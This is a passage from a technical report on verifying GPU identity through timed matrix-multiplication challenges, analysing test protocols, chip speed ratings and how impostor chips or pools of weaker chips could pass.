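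Measuring tools can also introduce errors. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, fixes the clock at a low speed by default to make its readings repeatable. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that on a GB200 system, the clock ran at 1.09 GHz instead of 2.06 GHz, and the same kernels took 1.82 to 1.84 times as long. A time limit based on such measurements would be far too long.

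With all these conditions fixed, a machine can be very consistent. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) matched the drivers, software and clock speeds of two desktop machines, warmed them up for at least two minutes and measured for at least ten. When they restarted the software and repeated the test, throughput typically varied by 0.4%. Averaging over ten minutes hides short fluctuations, so a ten-second challenge would vary more.

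### Other jobs, partitions and confidential computing

A second job on the same chip competes for arithmetic units, memory bandwidth and power. *KREX* (2026), which describes a system for sharing GPUs among automated programming tools, finds that only the timing step of testing a new kernel needs a GPU to itself. In a typical test, that step took 0.22 of the 2.6 seconds. The benchmark in *What Irregularity Costs* does not start if another process holds much of the GPU's memory.

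Some data-centre GPUs can also be split into partitions, each with a fixed share of the arithmetic units and memory, so that several customers can use one chip. A challenge sent to one partition measures only that share. The operator therefore has to turn partitioning off before the test, which means moving every customer off the chip.

Confidential-computing mode encrypts the data that passes between the GPU and the rest of the server. It should have little effect on the timing of a challenge that sends a short seed and returns a short hash, because most of the work happens inside the GPU. A verifier should still time genuine chips in the same mode, since starting a kernel also involves communication with the server.

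### A test protocol

These measurements suggest the following procedure:

1. The operator stops all other jobs on the chip, turns partitioning off, sets the power limit to its maximum and removes any clock pin.
2. The verifier supplies the kernel as a finished binary and specifies the driver and library versions. They are the same ones it used to time genuine chips.
3. The verifier sends a warm-up challenge that takes about a minute. The answer must be correct, but the time limit is loose.
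4. As soon as that answer arrives, the verifier sends a new seed and times a challenge of about ten seconds. The matrices follow the same rule as those used to set the time limit.
5. If the answer is late, the operator checks the cooling and the verifier repeats the test.

The timed part needs its own seed. If one seed covered both parts, an impostor could finish the warm-up early, hold back its answer and get a head start on the timed part. A separate seed prevents this, but an impostor that finishes the warm-up early can still cool down before answering, so the estimate of its speed should include the initial boost.

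A short burst test would take less of the operator's time, but it would require every genuine chip to start cool and idle, and network delays would matter more. A 10-millisecond delay adds 3% to a 0.3-second challenge but only 0.1% to a ten-second one. The sustained test is usually better for a remote verifier.

The main burden on the operator is the interruption. The whole site must pause so that all its chips can be tested at once, because otherwise one fast chip could answer for several. If saving the jobs, running the test and restarting takes ten minutes on 10,000 H100s, that uses about 1,700 chip-hours, or roughly $2,400 at Patel and Nishball's estimate of $1.42 per hour to own and run an H100. Customers may value the lost time more highly, and some services cannot stop for ten minutes. Starting 10,000 700-watt chips together also raises the site's load by up to 7 megawatts almost instantly,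 so the operator may need to stagger the start of the warm-up.

### Readings from an untrusted server

The verifier cannot directly observe most of the conditions it asks for, which is this protocol's weak point. The operator controls the server that holds the chip and reports its clock speed, temperature and power limit. Someone with administrator rights can change the power limit before a test, restore it afterwards and alter the readings in between.

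An operator could use false power readings to justify a longer time limit, although they would not make a slow impostor answer sooner. At registration, the operator could secretly limit its H100s to 500 watts while reporting 700. If the figures for double-precision multiplication apply, the chips would take about 21% longer than at full power. A verifier that based the time limit on those results would later accept an impostor that was slower than a genuine chip by the same margin. To avoid this, the verifier can time chips of the same model on machines it controls and question any registration that is unusually slow.

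An operator can also blame a late answer on heat and could support the excuse with a false temperature reading. The verifier can set a deadline for fixing the cooling and then test the chip again, without having to decide whether the excuse is true. A genuine chip that was merely too hot should pass the second test.

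## A single chip of another model as impostor

A verifier can time genuine chips in advance but does not know which hardware an adversary would put in their place. The practical approach is to list the candidates, start from their makers' speed ratings, and allow for any speed a skilled adversary could add.

### What makes an impostor plausible

A chip faster than the registered one is nearly always for sale. If every chip counted as a possible impostor, only the newest models could have a usable margin. A chip therefore counts as a plausible impostor only if the adversary can obtain it and it is cheaper, more plentiful or less restricted than the chip it stands in for.

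An adversary swaps out a genuine chip to sell it or use it elsewhere, and gains from this only if the substitute is worth less to the adversary than the genuine chip. The list of plausible impostors for the H100 therefore excludes Nvidia's B200. The B200 has more than twice the H100's throughput and could easily pass as an H100, but the adversary would lose by the exchange.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, belongs among the candidate impostors. It went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, is also a candidate. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* put its price at about $12,000.

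Cloud companies have a commercial motive to make the same substitution. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a provider or reseller who bills for one chip model and supplies another. In this case, a plausible impostor is any chip that is cheaper to run than the one billed.

The rule has a gap. A challenge lasts only minutes, so an adversary might briefly rent a faster chip instead of buying one. Scarcity makes this harder. In *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored discounted idle machines in one US region of Amazon's cloud for six days in March 2026. H100s were available 28.64% of the time and B200s never. A customer paying full price could probably get them more often. If borrowing is a serious possibility, no time limit set for the H100 will stop it, and the verifier has to rely on giving the adversary too little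 notice to arrange a rental.

### Rated speeds

The table gives 16-bit throughput for ordinary (dense) matrices. The ratings for Nvidia's data-centre chips come mainly from Nvidia's pages on the H100, the H200 and its eight-GPU boards, and from its datasheets for the A100 (2021), the H100 PCIe and a server with eight B200s (2026). The MI300X figures come from AMD (2024) and an AMD data sheet, and the MI355X figures from an AMD brochure and HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs*.

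Three rows have weaker sources. The B300 row comes from Verda's *NVIDIA B300 vs B200 complete GPU comparison to date*, a vendor's blog post, and the RTX 5090 row comes from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The H20 row comes from an unofficial slide reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit throughput (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Clock (MHz) | Maximum power (W) |
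|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 22 | 288 | – | – |
| MI355X | 2,520 | 8.0 | 288 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 7.7 | 270 | – | 1,100 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 7.7–8.0 | 180 | 1,970 | 1,000 |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 5.3 | 192 | 2,100 | 750 |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 1,830 | 700 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 1,830 | 700 |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 2.0 | 80 | 1,620 | 350 |
| A100 SXM, 80 GB | 312 | 2.0 | 80 | 1,410 | 400 |
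| RTX 5090 | 210 | 1.8 | 32 | 2,410 | 575 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 | – | 400 |

A rating is a chip's theoretical peak at a particular clock speed. *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, calculates this peak for several chips. The A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors, each doing 2,048 operations per clock cycle, so its peak at 1,410 MHz is 312 trillion operations per second. For most chips, the table lists the clock speed on which the rating is based, but for the B200 it lists the speed that Alpay and Alpay recorded for a rented chip.

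Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is now going into full production, and its ratings may still change. When Nvidia (2022) announced the H100, it expected 1,000 trillion operations per second from the SXM version and 800 trillion from the PCIe version. The final ratings were 989 trillion and 756 trillion.

Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists an older Huawei Ascend chip at 320 trillion operations per second, about level with the A100. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 would do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half the H100's 8-bit rating. A verifier who expects an Ascend impostor should time a current Ascend rather than rely on either figure.

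### Dense and sparse figures

Chipmakers often quote throughput for sparse matrices, in which a fixed share of the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. This usually doubles the figure. Nvidia's H100 page, for example, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the dense rating. The random matrices in a timed challenge have no such pattern of zeros, so only the dense figure applies.

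Nvidia's page on its eight-GPU boards mixes the two conventions. It lists a dense figure of 32 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for eight Rubins and a sparse figure of 36 quadrillion for eight B200s. Without the footnotes, Rubin looks slower than the B200, although Rubin's dense rating is 78% higher.

Some published tables are wrong. Jeong and colleagues label their figures as non-sparse and give correct dense values for the A100 and H100, but list the B200 at 4,500 trillion, its sparse rating. CodeSOTA's *MI300X. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026) gives the MI300X's dense 16-bit throughput as 2,615 trillion, twice AMD's own figure. Overstating an impostor's throughput may lead a verifier to give up on a margin that exists. Using a sparse figure for the genuine chip is more dangerous, because it doubles the apparent margin.

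Advertised figures for gaming cards need even more careful reading. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", which counts sparse 4-bit operations and is sixteen times the card's figure in the table.

The RTX 5090 also has two speed ratings for dense 16-bit matrix multiplication. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, and the card can keep the running sum in 16 or 32 bits. It reaches 419 trillion operations per second with 16-bit sums and 210 trillion with 32-bit sums. Nvidia's documentation for its RTX Blackwell cards shows the same halving. A challenge should therefore require 32-bit sums and check the answer closely enough to catch the coarser rounding of 16-bit sums.

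### Compute, memory and reversals

Whether one chip can stand in for another depends on which resource the challenge uses. The A100 and RTX 5090 are well behind the H100 in both compute and memory bandwidth, so they would be slower on a challenge limited by either. The H100 PCIe has 76% of the SXM version's rated compute but only 60% of its memory bandwidth, so it would fall further behind on a challenge limited by bandwidth.

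The H100 SXM and the H200 have identical compute ratings, so timing a matrix multiplication that keeps the arithmetic units busy will not reliably distinguish them. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more capacity. A challenge meant to stop an H100 from passing as an H200 therefore has to depend on memory bandwidth or capacity.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's rated compute but 19% more memory bandwidth. It would take more than six times as long as an H100 in a compute-heavy challenge if both reached the same share of their rated compute, but it would probably finish first in a challenge limited by memory bandwidth. A general benchmark can hide how much the result depends on the workload. Wccftech reported a single synthetic test in which the H20 came only 28% behind the H100.

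Some newer chips have lower ratings than older ones in particular number formats, because makers now devote more of the circuitry to the formats that AI uses. The A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, but Rubin can do only 250 trillion. Lockwood lists the B300 at 154 trillion on 8-bit integers. In double precision (64 bits), Lockwood lists it at 1.2 trillion, compared with the B200's 37 trillion.

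An 8-bit integer challenge may not stop a Rubin from passing as an A100, because the Rubin could do the same calculation in its much faster 16-bit floating-point units. Every 8-bit integer fits exactly into a 16-bit floating-point number, and the product of two is at most 16,384. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so it can hold the sum of 1,024 such products. An adversary could split each long sum into groups of 1,024 products and add up the group totals as integers. If the matrix units add at full 32-bit precision, the answer is exact and its hash matches.

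Nvidia similarly emulates double precision on Rubin's tensor cores. It lists 200 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication done this way, compared with 33 trillion for ordinary double precision. An impostor's rating in one format is therefore not a safe upper limit on its speed, so the verifier has to consider the fastest way to compute an acceptable answer in any format.

### Rated against achieved speed

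Real programs fall short of the rating by different amounts on different chips. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, timed matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta used to train a large language model. They filled the matrices with normally distributed random numbers and took the median of repeated runs.

| | Rated | Achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
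| H100 and H200, 16-bit | 989 | about 720 | 73% |
| MI300X, 16-bit | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| H100 and H200, 8-bit | 1,979 | about 1,280 | 65% |
| MI300X, 8-bit | 2,615 | about 990 | 38% |

The MI300X has a 32% higher 16-bit rating than the H100 but was 14% slower in the test. Patel and colleagues blamed AMD's software. They tested a version that an AMD engineer had built for them by hand, and the public release was even slower. For months, one of the two standard PyTorch commands for multiplying matrices had called the slower of AMD's two libraries.

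A verifier should not count on that 14%. The MI300X would need to run only 16% faster to match the H100's 720 trillion operations per second, which is 55% of the MI300X's rated speed. Its software has had two years to improve since the test, and an adversary needs only one fast kernel for one matrix size. If the MI300X reached the same share of its rated speed as the H100, it would be 32% faster than the H100.

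Some impostors can be ruled out by their rated speed alone. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so even at perfect efficiency it would take 2.3 times as long as an H100 SXM that achieves 720 trillion. The H100 PCIe is rated at 756 trillion, slightly above the SXM version's achieved speed, so its rating can't rule it out. The verifier needs to measure its speed with the best available code and cooling.

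Memory bandwidth leaves less room for such surprises. Nvidia's A100 datasheet gives a memory efficiency of 95%, and tests by Patel and colleagues did show the MI300X's memory bandwidth advantage over the H100 and H200.

### Better cooling, higher clocks and better code

An adversary who prepares one chip for one task can improve on ordinary measurements. For a compute-heavy challenge, a cautious estimate of the fastest time is:

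impostor's time = operations / (dense rating × clock gain × efficiency)

"Clock gain" is the highest clock speed the adversary could sustain divided by the clock speed on which the rating is based. Setting the efficiency to 1 gives a limit that no kernel using the ordinary method of multiplication in the rated format can beat.

The clock gain can exceed 1 even without overclocking. The H100 PCIe's rating assumes 1,620 MHz, but the board's maximum is 1,755 MHz. At that speed its peak would be 820 trillion operations per second, 8% above the rating. For the H100 SXM, Lockwood gives 1,830 MHz for low-precision work and 1,980 MHz for high-precision work, so the second speed is also about 8% above the first. Power limits rarely allow speeds this high during large multiplications.

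More power makes a chip faster, with diminishing returns. AMD sells what appears to be the same design in two versions. According to an AMD brochure, the MI350X draws up to 1,000 watts and runs at up to 2,200 MHz. The MI355X has the same number of compute units and draws up to 1,400 watts, but its maximum clock is only 9% higher. The gain in sustained speed could be larger, since the MI350X may have to slow down more under heavy load.

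An operator cannot normally raise a chip's power limit above the maker's maximum, but an adversary may be able to buy a version with a higher maximum. Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA A100 Tensor Core GPU* mentions an A100 with custom cooling that can draw up to 500 watts instead of 400. The A100 PCIe is rated at the same 312 trillion operations per second as the SXM version despite its limit of 300 watts, so the rating does not show how much speed the extra power adds.

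A generous estimate for an RTX 5090 might assume a 15% overclock and perfect efficiency. The card would then perform 241 trillion operations per second with 32-bit sums, and would still take three times as long as an H100 achieving 720 trillion. If the challenge allowed 16-bit sums, the card would reach 482 trillion under the same assumptions and take only 1.5 times as long. Allowing 16-bit sums would therefore help the adversary far more than any improvement in cooling.

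### Custom circuits

An adversary could also build a chip just for the challenge. How much that would help depends on how well the genuine chip already suits the task.

GPUs are poorly suited to hash puzzles, in which a computer hashes one input after another until a result meets a set condition. A GPU computes each hash as a long series of general instructions, fetching every instruction and moving data in and out of storage each time, while its matrix units sit idle. A custom circuit can wire the whole series directly into silicon. Bitcoin miners, who solve these puzzles, switched from GPUs to such circuits years ago, which compute more than a thousand times as many hashes per unit of energy. Cheap mining hardware could therefore easily beat a time limit based on a GPU's hashing speed.

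Matrix multiplication leaves much less to gain, because the tensor cores are already custom circuits for it. A designer could still remove the parts of a GPU that the challenge doesn't use and spend less energy moving data. Nvidia says that the H100's tensor cores save up to 30% of the power needed to deliver their inputs. But a new chip would need a comparable manufacturing process to compete. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100's die, which has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres.

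A custom chip that multiplied matrices faster than an H100 would itself be a valuable AI accelerator. An adversary able to make many of them would have better uses for them than imitating H100s, so the chip would be an implausible impostor for the same reason as a B200. A hashing circuit is useless for AI, so the adversary would give up little by using it as an impostor.

A timed challenge includes some hashing, since the chip has to expand the seed into matrices and hash the result. If those steps took a tenth of the time, an impostor with a custom circuit for them could save almost that tenth, so they should take a negligible share.

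### Two precedents for bounding the attacker

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem with verifiable delay functions, which Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch introduced in 2018. Computing such a function takes a set number of sequential steps, so extra processors do not speed it up, but anyone can check the result quickly. One use is a public lottery in which many people contribute random numbers before a deadline. If the result takes long enough to compute, the last contributor cannot work out before the deadline which number would win.

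The designer has to assume a maximum speed-up, A, which is how many times faster an attacker's best hardware could be than an ordinary machine. If an ordinary machine needs time D, the attacker needs at least D/A. If contributions are open for 10 minutes and A is 10, D must be more than 100 minutes.

A wrong assumption about computing speed can make a time estimate far too long. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required repeated squaring, which he expected to take about 35 years, allowing for faster chips. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary processor. Another team used a reprogrammable chip with a better squaring circuit and needed about two months of computing.

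A delay function can tolerate an attacker who is ten times faster, because the designer can make everyone wait longer. A timed challenge, however, works only if the impostor is slower than the genuine chip to begin with, because doubling the work doubles the time for both and leaves the ratio between them about the same.

Work on authenticating physical devices comes closer to a timed challenge. In 2011, Mehrdad Majzoobi and Farinaz Koushanfar proposed a time-bounded scheme for reprogrammable chips. Tiny differences in signal delay make each chip respond differently to inputs. Someone who knows all the delays can simulate the responses, but more slowly than the chip produces them, so the verifier sets a time limit that the chip can meet but the simulation can't. Ulrich Rührmair had proposed a related idea in 2009, called SIMPL systems ("simulation possible, but laborious"). In these systems,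 the description of the device is public, and security rests entirely on the device being faster than any simulation of it.

In both schemes, an impostor has to imitate the physics of one particular device, which takes many digital steps for each physical one. A GPU impostor avoids this slowdown because it only has to multiply the same matrices. The verifier could slow it slightly by requiring results to be rounded exactly as the registered model rounds them. A chip whose matrix units round differently would then need extra instructions to reproduce that rounding.

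### Dating and revising the list

The genuine chip's speed stays much the same for years, while plausible impostors get faster. Nvidia rates the RTX 3070 Ti, 4070 Ti and 5070 Ti, three generations of one class of gaming card, at 43.5, 80.2 and 87.9 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit sums. The rating doubled over two generations, but most of the increase came in the first step. At the average rate, a margin of 1.5 would disappear in a little over one generation, and a jump as large as the first would eliminate it in a single generation.

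Availability also changes. *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, a post by the reseller Exxact, says the H200 has replaced the H100 for new orders, although some H100 stock may remain. A chip that is too scarce or valuable to be a plausible impostor this year may be common on the second-hand market in three years. A change in export rules can have the same effect much faster.

Each entry on the list should therefore carry the date, the source of the chip's rating, whether that rating is for dense arithmetic, and the software version behind any measured speed. A yearly review seems a reasonable minimum. A new chip, a large price cut, a change in export rules or a much faster kernel should prompt an earlier one. Each time limit should expire with the list it is based on, so that a registration from 2026 does not still rely on that year's impostors in 2030.

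## A pool of weaker chips as impostor

An adversary without a single fast enough chip may be able to pool several slower ones. Each chip does part of the challenge, and a server assembles the answer. Four RTX 5090s have a combined 16-bit rating of 838 trillion operations per second, more than the 720 trillion that an H100 achieved in tests by Patel and colleagues. Whether the pool would finish first depends on how much data its chips must exchange.

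### How long a pool takes

A simple formula estimates the time:

pool time = operations / (n × speed of one member) + data exchanged / link bandwidth + rounds × link latency

Here n is the number of members, and "data exchanged" is the number of bytes each member must receive. Link bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a member can receive while all the others are also exchanging data. A round is an exchange that the members must complete before they can continue, and latency is the delay before the first byte arrives.

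Theorists of parallel computing use the same model. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) models the time for each message as a fixed delay plus a time per word, and adds a time for each arithmetic operation. Every pair of processors in the model has its own link, so messages never queue. Real links are often shared, so the model overestimates the pool's speed, which is the safer error for a verifier.

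In one respect, though, the formula overestimates the pool's time, because it adds its terms as if the chips stopped computing while data moved. A skilled programmer can send finished parts of a result while the chip works on the rest. With perfect overlap, and ignoring latency, the pool needs only the longer of its computing time and its transfer time. A real pool's time falls somewhere between the two estimates.

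Splitting a job saves time only if it shortens the work by more than the exchanges add. Bhimani and colleagues saw both outcomes when they split language models across their two desktop machines. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the pair produced its first token in 60 to 82% of the time one machine needed. With a 128-token prompt and a small model in 4-bit numbers, the pair took 83 milliseconds and one machine took 37.

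### One large multiplication

A challenge consisting of one large GEMM gives almost no protection against a pool. Each entry of the product depends only on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The adversary can divide the product into rectangular tiles, give each member one tile and send the seed to all of them. Each member then generates the rows and columns it needs, so the input matrices never have to cross the links. If the challenge uses a tree of hashes, each member can also hash its own tile and send back only a few bytes.

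The chips in the pool duplicate some work. If the tiles of eight chips form two rows of four, each chip has to generate half of one matrix and a quarter of the other, which is three-eighths of the input data rather than the one-eighth it would generate without duplication. But generating the data should take a small share of the time, so the pool finishes before the genuine chip roughly when its combined speed is higher.

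Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, timed 16-bit multiplications on the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card of the same generation as the RTX 5090. The card reached 378 to 386 trillion operations per second, about three-quarters of its rating. At the same share of its own rating, an RTX 5090 would reach about 160 trillion, so beating an H100 at 720 trillion would take five. Four would be enough if they reached their full rating, which is conceivable because the RTX 5090's matrix units run at half speed with 32-bit sums and so may stay further from the power limit. Two RTX PRO 6000s would also be enough, at 772 trillion.

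Monfared and colleagues write that GEMM challenges are difficult to outsource to small GPUs, but they did not test a pool of them. In their GEMM puzzle, the GPU repeats the multiplication with different inputs until a result meets a set condition. Members of a pool could try inputs separately and would need to communicate only when one succeeded.

### A chain of multiplications

In a chain, each multiplication needs the result of the one before. The simplest version multiplies repeatedly by a fixed matrix A, so that X₁ = AX₀, X₂ = AX₁ and so on. In exact arithmetic, an adversary can compute X₃₂ with six multiplications instead of 32 by squaring A five times to get A³² and then multiplying by X₀. Scrambling every entry with a fixed nonlinear rule after each step removes this shortcut.

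But scrambling single entries does not stop a pool, because each column of the new matrix still depends only on the same column of the old one. Each member can keep a full copy of A and its own share of the columns, and run the whole chain on those columns without contacting the others.

To force an exchange, the challenge has to mix the columns between steps. One way is to transpose the matrix, which turns its rows into columns. Suppose the matrices are N × N with two-byte entries. After a multiplication, each of the n members holds N/n columns of the product. For the next step it needs N/n rows of that product, and it already holds one nth of their entries. It has to receive the rest from the other members:

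data received per step = 2(n−1)N²/n² bytes

Let R be the speed of the genuine chip, r the speed of one member and B the link bandwidth. A step takes 2N³ operations, so the genuine chip and the pool tie when

2N³/R = 2N³/(nr) + 2(n−1)N²/(n²B)

Dividing by 2N² and solving for N gives the tie point:

N = [(n−1)/(n²B)] / [1/R − 1/(nr)]

For N × N matrices, the arithmetic grows with N³, while the data exchanged between pool members grows only with N². The pool therefore overtakes the genuine chip once the matrices are large enough, unless its combined speed nr is no higher than the genuine chip's speed R, in which case it is never faster. With eight members at 160 trillion operations per second each, a genuine chip at 650 trillion and links of 25 gigabytes per second, the two take equal time when N is about 5,800.

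With perfect overlap, the pool wins as soon as the exchange takes less time than the genuine chip's arithmetic, provided that nr exceeds R. The tie point is then

N = (n−1)R/(n²B)

For the same inputs, that is about 2,800.

### Link speeds and the tie point

Gaming cards have slow links to each other. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and has to use PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server. Nvidia's driver also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so the data has to pass through the server's memory.

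In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed this block with a modified driver on servers of eight RTX 5090s, which they used to train a language model. They also changed Nvidia's software to allow direct transfers between servers.

| | Direct transfers blocked | Direct transfers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 14.3 µs | 0.4 µs |
| One card to another | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Four cards on one processor, all exchanging | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
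| Eight cards in one server, all exchanging | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| 24 cards in three servers, all exchanging | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

The last three rows come from a test in which the cards add up their data and each receives the total. A transposition sends data in a different pattern, so these bandwidths are only approximate for it. An adversary can modify a driver as easily as a university laboratory can, so the right-hand column is the safer guide.

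The tie points below are for an H100 at 720 trillion operations per second and a pool of eight RTX 5090s at 160 trillion each.

| Bandwidth per card | Tie point without overlap | Tie point with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 14.75 GB/s | 12,200 | 5,300 |
| 27.34 GB/s | 6,600 | 2,900 |
| 56 GB/s | 3,200 | 1,400 |

The 56 GB/s row assumes that all eight cards can use their full link speed at once. They could not do this in the tests, although Luo and colleagues think an extra PCIe switch might bring them closer. If the cards reached their full rating of 209.5 trillion operations per second, the tie points without overlap in the first two rows would fall to about 9,400 and 5,050.

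Latency matters little for this pool. If each member receives seven messages per step, one after another, and direct transfers are blocked, the delays add up to 100 microseconds. That raises the tie point from 12,200 to 12,700. Allowing direct transfers reduces the increase to about 50.

The verifier can respond by choosing smaller matrices, as long as the genuine chip still runs at full speed on them. Yadav and colleagues found that the plug-in H100 NVL ran faster at N = 4,096 (533 trillion operations per second) than at N = 16,384 (450 trillion). They did not test square matrices below 4,096. An H100 running at 720 trillion operations per second would finish a multiplication with N = 2,048 in 24 microseconds, which is short enough that the fixed time needed to start each kernel begins to matter.

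At N = 4,096 with direct transfers allowed, the eight-card pool would take 27% longer than the H100 if it did not overlap the data exchange with computation, but 30% less time if it overlapped them perfectly. Whether the pool beats the H100 therefore depends on how well the adversary's programmer can overlap the two. Before relying on a transposing chain, a verifier should have someone try to write the fastest pool program.

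Better scheduling can also speed up the exchange itself. *SyclKittens* (2026) spread one multiplication over 12 Intel GPU units, with fast links within each pair and slower links between pairs. Sending each piece of data only once over the slow links, then copying it within the pair, made the whole multiplication 2.15 times as fast at N = 6,144 and 1.42 times as fast at N = 12,288. The smaller matrix gained more because the exchange took up a larger share of its time.

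### Pools with fast links

Older data-centre chips make a more dangerous pool than gaming cards because they have NVLink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists total NVLink bandwidths of 600 gigabytes per second for the A100, 900 for the H100 and 1,800 for the B200, with half of each total available in each direction. Real transfers can come fairly close to the ratings. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured 48.4 gigabytes per second one way over two NVLink lines and 174 over eight, against ratings of about 50 and 200.

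*Mixed-Precision Communication-Avoiding SGD for Generalized Linear Models on GPUs* (2026) measured 223 to 286 trillion operations per second for 16-bit multiplication on an A100, depending on matrix shape. Four A100s would therefore achieve 892 to 1,144 trillion. With 300 gigabytes per second each way, their tie point against the H100 is between 1,200 and 2,300 without overlap, and about 450 with it.

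Latency matters much more for this pool than for the RTX 5090s. A fixed delay of 10 microseconds per exchange would raise the tie point of the faster A100s from 1,200 to 2,600. Such delays can cancel the benefit of a fast link. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), two workstation cards exchanged small messages at 5.27 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 5.52 over PCIe. But an H100 is also unlikely to run at full speed on matrices this small, so a transposing chain cannot reliably exclude four linked A100s.

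### Mixing both matrices

The transposing chain needs little exchange because A never changes and every member can keep a copy. Members would have to exchange more if both factors changed at every step. For example, each step could multiply the latest product by a copy of itself with every entry scrambled.

Suppose eight members again divide the product into two rows of four tiles. To compute its tile, each member needs half the rows and a quarter of the columns of the latest matrix. These overlap, so together they contain five-eighths of the entries. The member already holds one-eighth of the matrix, so it must receive half, or N² bytes. This is 4.6 times as much as in the transposing chain, and the tie point rises by the same factor.

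| Pool against an H100 | Transposing chain | Both factors change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight RTX 5090s, no overlap | 6,600 | 30,100 |
| Eight RTX 5090s, perfect overlap | 2,900 | 13,200 |
| Four fast A100s, no overlap | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Four fast A100s, perfect overlap | 450 | 1,200 |

The RTX 5090 rows assume direct transfers. At N = 8,192, where the matrices are large enough to keep the H100 busy, eight RTX 5090s would take at least 1.6 times as long as the H100 even with perfect overlap, but the four A100s would still finish before the H100.

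A cleverer division of the work would probably not help the pool much. Al Daas and colleagues proved a lower bound on the data a processor must access to do its share of a matrix multiplication. For eight processors and two separate square inputs, the bound is 0.75N² entries, counting both the inputs and the product. The tiles described above need 0.875N².

Larger pools need less exchange per member, but they soon outgrow a single server. The B200 reached 1,518 to 1,672 trillion operations per second in tests by Yadav and colleagues, so beating it would take at least ten RTX 5090s at 160 trillion each. Bandwidth per card is lower and more variable between servers than within one. Golden and colleagues found that large exchanges among H200s in one server took almost the same time on every run, whereas the slowest exchanges between servers took up to ten times the average. A ten-second chain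 at N = 4,096 has about 110,000 steps on a B200, so a pool would encounter slow exchanges many times in one test and could not pass by being lucky once.

### Strictly sequential chains

A pool is no faster than one of its chips on a strictly sequential chain, such as the repeated squaring in the delay functions described earlier, because each step is too small to divide among chips.

The speed of a single chain depends on clock speed and on how many ticks each step takes, and AI accelerators have no advantage in either. The general-purpose units of an H100 run at up to 1.98 GHz, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). Alpay and Alpay list 1.97 GHz for a B200, 2.47 GHz for an RTX 5090 and 2.62 GHz for an RTX PRO 6000. If a step takes the same number of ticks on each chip, a single RTX 5090, which is a gaming card, would finish the chain in about 20% less time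 than the H100 and pass the test.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) are built for sequential work. In *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), one core of a laptop processor performed about 140,000 successive squarings per second in the delay function of the Chia blockchain. *PoSME* (2026) tested a chain of memory reads in which each read determines the address of the next. GPUs did worse than CPUs because each read must finish before the next can start, and high memory bandwidth does not shorten that wait.

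Any delay function's guarantee holds only if no machine exceeds an assumed maximum speed, and *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) states that it does not exclude a faster machine. If a chain's time limit is loose enough for an H100 to pass, a good CPU will pass too.

Running many chains at once makes use of the GPU's parallel units again, but it also makes a pool of weaker chips a plausible impostor again. Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 independent squaring chains together on a T4, a small older GPU. A pool could divide those chains among its members without any exchange of data between them. The pool would need at least as long as one member takes to complete a single chain, but above that minimum it would benefit from its members' full combined speed.

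### Pooled memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth adds up across a pool just as arithmetic speed does, and matching an accelerator's bandwidth takes fewer chips than matching its arithmetic speed. Two RTX 5090s have a combined rating of 3.6 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 SXM, and three exceed the H200's 4.8. Two or three chips are therefore enough to match these accelerators' bandwidth if each can read its share of the data independently.

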